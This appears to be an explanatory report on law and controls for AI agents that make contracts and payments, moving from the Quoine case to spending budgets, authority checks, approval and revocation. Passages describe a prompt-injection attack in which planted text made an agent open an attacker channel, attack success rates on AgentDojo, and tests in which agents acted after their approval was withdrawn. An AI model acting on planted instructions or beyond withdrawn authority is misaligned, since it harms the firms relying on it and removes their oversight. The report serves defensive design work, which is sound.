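Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers on it through its own program. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program, which then stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. By 19 April, few orders were left. The exchange's software wrongly classified two customers as unable to cover their loans of ether, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

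That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its program normally calculated prices from other orders on the exchange, but when there were too few, it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. As a result of the mistake in updating passwords, the two customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price.

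Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and reversed the entries in everyone's accounts. B2C2 sued and won on breach of contract by a four-to-one majority, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a notice on its website about cancelling trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found no term that gave it the right to cancel these trades.

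Quoine also argued that the trades were void because of the customers' mistake. At common law, this defence requires that one party was mistaken about a term of the contract and that the other actually knew of the mistake. The majority found that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term.

The majority added that B2C2 had not known of any mistake. Because programs had made the contracts, they looked at what B2C2's programmer knew between writing the program and the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect the firm, and he learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades.

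The majority based this reasoning on deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. A language model may respond differently each time to the same input, and its developer does not choose its individual offers. A court could still ask what the firm running the agent knew, because under the judgment it also matters what a person knew if they discovered a mistake and let the program keep running.

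The retailer would have a better argument than Quoine's customers on one point, because its mistake was about the quantity, which is a term of the contract. But under the common-law test it would still have to prove that the supplier knew about the mistake. An order ten times the usual size is some evidence of a mistake, though a growing business might also place one. If the supplier's software accepted the order automatically, perhaps nobody at the supplier looked at it.

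### Laws on automated contracts

A firm cannot escape a contract just because software made it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost all US states have adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

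The state act lets an individual avoid the effect of a mistake made while dealing with another party's automated system if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the error promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. This protects a shopper who types 10 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page, but it was not written for a firm whose own agent orders the wrong quantity.

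The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under the published text (UNCITRAL, 2025), an automated system's action is attributed to whoever uses the system to take that action, unless the parties to the contract have agreed on another procedure for attributing it. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

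Under an optional article, a party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the party seeking to rely on it knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that it was unexpected. The parties can agree otherwise. The knowledge condition is easier to meet than the common-law test in Quoine because it does not require actual knowledge.

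The first condition may cause more trouble for users of general agents. If firms learn that agents often confuse cases with units, a supplier could argue that the retailer should have expected this mistake. Firms can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing on a remedy in advance, such as a right to cancel any automated order within 24 hours.

### Who bears the loss

If nobody can reverse a payment, someone has to bear the loss. US law has different rules for different kinds of payment, and none was written with AI agents in mind. A law-firm alert on the legal commentary site Mondaq explains how these rules would probably apply when an agent exceeds its instructions.

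Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. If a consumer gives an agent the credentials to make payments, the law presumes that the agent's transfers are authorized, even if they go beyond what the consumer wanted. A user who allowed $300 for a flight and got one for $900 would therefore probably have no claim against the bank. The presumption no longer applies if the user had already told the bank that the agent no longer had permission.

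Under Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit cards, a payment is authorized if the person who started it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably includes an agent that exceeded its actual authority. The consumer can still dispute goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and if the dispute succeeds, the seller usually bears the loss. A dispute over a $900 flight that matches its description would be weak, though the alert warns that unhappy customers have an incentive to present regret as a delivery problem.

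Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers commercial payment orders and wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. A firm whose agent wired $200,000 instead of $20,000 would usually have to recover the money from the recipient.

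These rules mostly settle disputes between users and their banks. Whether the company that supplied the agent should compensate the user depends on their contract and on general legal principles. Suppose an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user stated but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again, which no sensible traveller would want. A court would have to decide whether a usable connection was an implied condition.

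Another article on Mondaq calls purchases "misauthorized" when the agent and the credential were genuine but the result was not what the user had delegated. The user, the seller, the payment company and the agent's provider may each have a plausible case and only part of the record. According to the article, many of these disputes are likely to depend on who can prove their version of events. AP2's signed mandates could supply part of that proof.

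None of the payment rules would help the retailer while its invoice is unpaid, because no bank has moved any money. If the retailer refuses to pay and the supplier refuses to take the goods back, their dispute will be about the contract.

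## Controls that cover several kinds of action

The retailer needed a control that covered orders, payments and credit together, because a card limit alone could not stop its mistaken order. Some such controls are familiar office practice, while others are research prototypes that only their designers have tested.

### Narrowing what an agent can do

The simplest way to block an error is to remove an action it depends on. A firm can replace a browser and a code interpreter with a fixed menu of typed actions, which are tools that each do one job and accept only certain inputs. If the retailer's ordering tool had taken quantities in units and converted them to cases, the agent could not have confused the two. Without a tool for accepting credit, the agent could not have replaced the refused card payment with an invoice.

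*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial system with 85 tools for managing repairs, training and other work across brands and stores. Of these, 45 only read information, 24 change records within the user's own area, and 16 have irreversible or wider effects. Before a tool runs, software checks the form of the inputs, whether the user's role may use the tool, and which stores' records the tool may access. For example, a store manager's agent can search for repair requests only in that manager's stores.

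The researchers gave the same language model 50 tasks with these tools and with a conventional interface. It completed 44 with the new tools and 32 with the conventional interface, and needed a person's help on 3 instead of 11. Much of the gain came from letting the agent describe a store in words while ordinary software found its identifier. Average response times rose from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds. The test shows that typed tools can be easy for an agent to use, but it doesn't measure how much an agent loses by giving up its browser, because both versions used a fixed set of actions.

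Dividing the work between agents with separate credentials prevents failures from spreading through a shared credential, but it creates more handovers. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handovers, in which software can check each field of a message. A quantity field that always includes its unit would be harder to misread than a sentence.

Reid and colleagues suggest that firms could tightly restrict the scope of agents that deal with strangers on the open internet. This suits tasks such as helping customers choose from a catalogue, turning insurance claims into structured data or handling refund requests. The firm limits what all its agents could do collectively, sets procedures for them to follow, and has testers try to break the limits.

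The firm also has to keep its agents from gaining new actions during a conversation. Zenity Labs planted text that made an OpenClaw agent set up a new Telegram connection and accept messages from the attacker through it. To prevent this, a firm can let its agents connect only to approved services and keep them from opening web addresses that strangers send.

A locked-down agent is much less useful for open-ended work. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes containment as nested layers, from an isolated program to limits on files, network connections, requests and spending. Huang and Zhou see the main difficulty as finding the tightest set of layers in which the agent can still do its job.

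### One budget for every kind of action

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a budget that all of an agent's actions share. The firm gives each resource a score for the harm an agent could do with it, based on three ratings from 0 to 1:

score = 0.4 × reach + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity.

Reach is the share of people or systems affected. Muruaga gives these examples:

| Resource | Reach | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
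|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Customer's personal data | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| E-mail to an outsider | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

Software outside the language model adds up the scores as the agent works and refuses any action that would exceed the budget. The agent therefore doesn't get a new budget by switching from a card to an e-mail. This limits both failures that pass through a commitment and those in which the agent tries another route after a refusal.

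The budget also covers helpers, which are agents that the first agent gives work to. An agent with budget *B* that has already used *U* can use a permitted resource only if the resource's score is at most *B* − *U*. A helper's permissions cannot be wider than those of the agent that appointed it, its *B* cannot be higher, and its *U* starts at the amount that agent has already used. The helper can therefore reach only what the first agent could have reached. The same argument applies to the helper's own helpers, so reach never grows along the chain, which is Muruaga's containment theorem.

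If the first agent has a budget of 2 and uses 0.78 to e-mail an outsider, it has 1.22 left. Muruaga suggests giving each helper 70 percent of the previous budget, which is 1.4 here. After subtracting the 0.78 already used, a helper would start with 0.62, enough to edit the shared document but not to access the customer's data.

The theorem compares agents along a single chain. Two helpers working side by side could each spend 0.62, or 1.24 in total, which is more than the first agent had left. To prevent that, the firm needs one counter for all of them. The theorem also assumes that every action goes through the checkpoint and that the scores stay consistent, and its guarantee covers only one session.

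The scores are the weakest part of the method. An e-mail gets 0.78 whether the agent is asking for a price or accepting an invoice for $200,000, because Muruaga leaves the contents of an action to other controls. Legal duties also fit the scale poorly. A promise to buy from only one supplier might rate 0.1 for reach, 0.9 for irreversibility and 0.2 for sensitivity. Its score would be 0.44, about the same as for editing a team document, even if it cost the firm millions.

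A firm could instead set separate limits for different kinds of harm. Muruaga's full budget has six, including limits on irreversible effects, data sensitivity and computing costs. With separate limits, an agent cannot use savings on purchases to justify a data leak, although someone still has to decide how high to set each limit.

Muruaga tested the design in 99 delegation scenarios, and all produced the expected result. This supports the claim that the program follows its rules, but not the choice of scores. Larger tests covered the whole system, which also blocks forbidden combinations and actions unrelated to the task. In these tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attacker controlled the model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, 75 to 100 percent of attempts to send data or money to an attacker succeeded without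 the system, depending on the type of task, and none succeeded with it.

On another benchmark, 60.4 percent of attacks that needed only one harmful action still succeeded, because the agent had permission to take it. The retailer's mistaken order was also a single permitted action.

The protection also reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed. The average loss was 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. Without approvals, the success rate in banking tasks fell from 68.8 to 50.0 percent. These tests covered all the checks at once, so they do not show how much of the protection or inconvenience came from the shared budget.

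### Tracking where data came from

Another control labels each piece of data with its source and keeps the label as the data moves between tools. Before a payment, software can check whether the account number came from the user, a trusted supplier record or an unknown web page. This helps prevent wrong records and leaks, because a program can refuse to act on data from an untrusted source.

The CaMeL design (2025) separates an agent's plan from the data it reads, so text in a supplier's e-mail can provide a value, such as a price, but cannot add a step to the plan. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that designs with a fixed plan can be too restrictive when an agent has to discover the right target while working. For example, an agent asked to order from the cheapest supplier cannot know which supplier that is until it has read the quotes.

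One system lets the agent change its plan but checks every tool call. The system reduces each call to a short record of facts, including whether the task permits the tool, where the inputs came from and whether an approval is still pending. It then applies fixed rules to allow or refuse the call. Because the set of possible records is finite, a program can search all of them in advance for any that the rules would allow but a security requirement forbids.

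This search can prove that the rules are consistent with the requirements, but not that a record is true, because a language model fills in some of the facts, such as the source of an input, and may get them wrong. The researchers report that fewer attacks succeeded on two benchmarks and that agents could still complete their tasks.

Muruaga also tested a simplified form of data tracking, which blocked messages to outsiders once an agent had read sensitive data. With it, 1.7 percent of 544 attempts to steal data succeeded, but so did 59.2 percent of 510 attempts to cause direct harm, almost the same rate as with Muruaga's own system. A more complete tracking system might do better, but knowing where data came from gives little protection when the harmful action doesn't depend on moving sensitive data.

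Tracking would not have caught the retailer's mistake either. The number 40 came from a trusted request, and its label would have been correct all the way to the order form. The retailer also needed to track what the number measured.

### Checking authority at the moment of commitment

An approval that is valid when an agent starts work can be out of date by the time the agent acts. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company's practical remedy is then to use the marketplace's dispute process.

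The company could have prevented this by making the agent confirm its authority just before accepting the deal. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, turns this idea into a general rule with five conditions:

- The approval is still in force.
- The facts behind it have not changed.
- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
- It covers exactly this action.
- Nobody has cancelled the task or closed the route the agent is using.

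A single approval must meet all five conditions. Suppose a manager approves a supplier's first offer, then approves a revised offer but withdraws the second approval. If a program checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether the revised offer is current, both checks will correctly pass, and the program will let the agent accept the revised offer even though no valid approval covers it.

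The check and the action also have to happen as one indivisible step, or the approval could change between them. This is fairly easy when one database holds both the approvals and the orders. For cases where the buyer keeps the approvals and the seller keeps the orders, Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, a permission for one exact action that works once and soon expires. The seller would accept the deal only with a valid reservation. The buyer might be unable to withdraw a 60-second reservation before it expired, but the agent could not use it days later.

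Deployed products have had this kind of problem. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, the approval still applied after something had changed. For instance, someone could rewrite a script after a user approved it but before it ran. The advisories show that the flaw existed, but not how often it caused harm.

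*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) describes similar risks in eight production agents. Matching a new action more closely to the user's earlier consent reduced these risks but did not remove them, because circumstances could still change between the consent and the action.

Santos-Grueiro also tested how agents respond when their authority changes during a task. Five language models had instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often the models completed the task without authority.

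| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has lower totals because its provider refused some requests. In many runs without a signal, the agents had no way to discover the change. A status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it in 34 of 36 runs, but helped much less with models that rarely checked it. A firm therefore cannot assume that an agent will look up its current authority just because it can.

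When the service checked the authority itself, no unauthorized change went through, as the design guarantees. The check added less than a millisecond on average. The larger drawback was unfinished work. Each model had 42 protected runs in which it could have fixed the problem and continued with valid authority, but the models did so in only 9 to 30 of them.

In a separate coding test where the service checked only the state of the code, the three models from OpenAI and Anthropic published all 12 software releases whose approval had been withdrawn. They published none when the service also checked the approval. After 11 of 12 refusals that followed an unannounced withdrawal, the agents published to a test environment instead, as their instructions allowed. This alternative was safe because it required its own approval.

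A check at the moment of commitment would have stopped the retailer's order for 400 units only if the approval had been specific, such as 40 units for no more than $20,000. An approval to "restock this product" could have covered an order of either size.

### More scrutiny for bulk and irreversible actions

A firm may not want to investigate every small change as carefully as a large purchase. The system that Pan and Hou describe gives each tool a starting risk level from 0 (low) to 3 (critical) and adjusts it for the particular request. The level rises by one for each of these conditions:

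- The action affects more than ten records.
- It handles more than five items in a batch.
- It reaches another brand.
- It overwrites published material.
- Nobody can undo it.

The level falls by one if the action affects a single record, and by one if it stays within the user's own store. A person has to approve any action at level 2 or above.

Creating one repair request is a low-risk action. If an agent creates 50 in its user's own store, the size and the batch each add one risk level, and staying within a single store subtracts one, so the request reaches level 1 and goes ahead. If the 50 requests go to stores of another brand, the total is 3 and the agent has to wait. For riskier tools, the system also shows what would change before making any changes. Twenty-five of the 85 tools offer this preview.

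Over four weeks, agents made 1,247 requests to change something. On average, the system raised the risk level for 18.3 percent of such requests, or about 228 if that rate applies to all of them. Pan and Hou judged 23 of these increases unnecessary, roughly one in ten. The figures come from the system's own developers and don't show how many risky requests went through without extra scrutiny.

Rules like these depend on counting the right thing. An order for 400 units is one record, so the rule for more than ten records would not apply to the retailer's mistake. To catch it, the rule would have to count units, which would also delay some genuine large orders.

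### Human approval

A person can stop an error on any of the six paths if the approval request reaches them before the action and contains enough information to show the mistake. Reid and colleagues recommend requiring approval for consequential actions, such as purchases above a set value. They note that this makes the system slower and harder to expand, and that agents may act faster than people can review them.

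Huang and Zhou warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests start to approve them by reflex. They recommend that a firm sort actions into three groups by how easily it can reverse them and how much damage they could do. Software blocks the dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person.

This advice is plausible, but Huang and Zhou don't measure how quickly reviewers of AI agents become less careful. The tests with a simulated approver don't measure this either, because a simulated person doesn't get tired.

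The number of requests matters even if a reviewer stays alert. With 100 requests to review in an hour, a reviewer has 36 seconds for each. If software approves 80 routine requests, the reviewer has three minutes for each of the other 20. This helps only if the serious mistakes are among those 20, so the firm should regularly check a sample of the requests the software approved.

An approval also has to apply to the action the person saw. In Muruaga's design, each approval works only once and only for the exact action and inputs. Pan and Hou's system saves the inputs while the request waits and uses the same ones after approval. The facts may still change under either design, so a firm may need to check them again at the moment of commitment.

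In Pan and Hou's system, the agent can continue with other tasks while it waits for a person's approval. This saves time, but it can cause problems if those tasks assume that the person will approve.

### Withdrawing an agent's authority

When a firm finds an agent making mistakes, it can stop the program and revoke its credentials, much as a trading firm uses a kill function. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why this may not stop the agent's work. The agent may already have given credentials to other agents, scheduled jobs, put messages in queues or made reservations at other firms. A supplier that has accepted an order may have no reason to check the agent's credential again before shipping.

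Cancelling a task may not be enough either. Under the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other, a cancellation is a request for the other system to stop. That system may confirm receipt while part of the work continues.

Stopping everything the agent has interacted with could also stop work that someone else authorized. For example, a warehouse program might be working for both the faulty purchasing agent and a manager with separate authority. Shutting the program down would interrupt the manager's work, but leaving it running might let it finish the faulty order.

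Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that withdraws one source of authority across several firms:

1. The firm stops anyone from issuing new permissions based on the withdrawn authority.
2. Each provider blocks further actions under that authority at the point where they would take effect.
3. Each provider accounts for the actions it accepted before the block and for any work still open.
4. Work that also has valid authority from another source continues under that authority alone.
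5. The firm compares the messages that providers sent and received.

The last step matters because a message may be on its way between two providers when both correctly report that they have nothing waiting.

The result is "stopped", "still active" or "unknown". If a provider gives no reliable information and cannot block the action, the result stays unknown, however long the firm waits. A firm that treats silence as success might tell its staff that an order has stopped while the goods are still on their way.

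The researchers tested the procedure in 17 scenarios they built, and all gave the expected results. A scheduled action still took effect in two runs where they only cancelled the task and in one where they only withdrew the underlying authority. It did not take effect in the runs where they also blocked the action at the point where it would happen. These results support the explanation of why cancellation can fail, but the tests involved no real suppliers.

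The procedure can block actions taken through shared credentials, scheduled software and tasks given to other agents. It does not reverse anything a provider accepted before the block, so the firm may still need a saga's compensating actions. It also requires every provider to track whose authority each piece of work depends on, which most providers have little reason to do for one customer.

### What a firm can do without its counterparties

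A firm can start using each of these controls in its own systems, but several become much stronger when other firms cooperate.

| Control | What the firm can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower tools and credentials | Remove tools and access from its agents | Separate access rights where an outside service offers only broad ones |
| Shared budget | Count actions that pass through its own checkpoint | Reports of further actions that its agents start elsewhere |
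| Data tracking | Label data in its own systems | Labels that stay attached after the data leaves |
| Check at commitment | Check the approval before sending an acceptance | A seller that refuses deals without a current permission |
| Scrutiny of bulk and irreversible actions | Hold unusual requests | Suppliers that question unusual orders |
| Human approval | Pause its own agent | Time to review a deal before it becomes binding |
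| Revocation | Withdraw its own credentials and stop local work | Blocks on queued work, with proof that it has stopped |

In a 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Reid and colleagues sort controls by who can apply them. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to any action. Reid and colleagues suggest that firms trading in a shared marketplace agree on what terms such as "place order" and "delivery" mean. Before a deal becomes binding, both agents would state its terms in a fixed format, and a clearance period would give people time to object.

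These measures would suit the retailer's problem well. A statement that the order was for 400 units at a total of $200,000 would have let software compare it with the request for 40. If the software missed the difference, a buyer could still have noticed it during the clearance period. However, the supplier would have to wait before shipping and might charge customers more for the right to withdraw.

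The report also recommends ways to verify which firm an agent represents and signed records that investigators can link across firms. A signature would commit the firm to its account of what happened, though it would not prove that an action took place. Firms would report incidents to each other and test their agents together, since no firm can inspect every agent that its own agents will deal with.

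According to Reid and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries back, found that agents pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene when something goes wrong. Industry bodies such as the security organisation OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance also publish guidance. Muruaga, who contributes to both, says their publications identify threats but do not specify how to enforce limits while an agent is running.

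Each firm therefore still has to choose its own limits and negotiate the rest. A large retailer may be able to make a clearance period a condition of its supply contracts, but a small one will more often have to accept its suppliers' terms and restrict what its agent can agree to.
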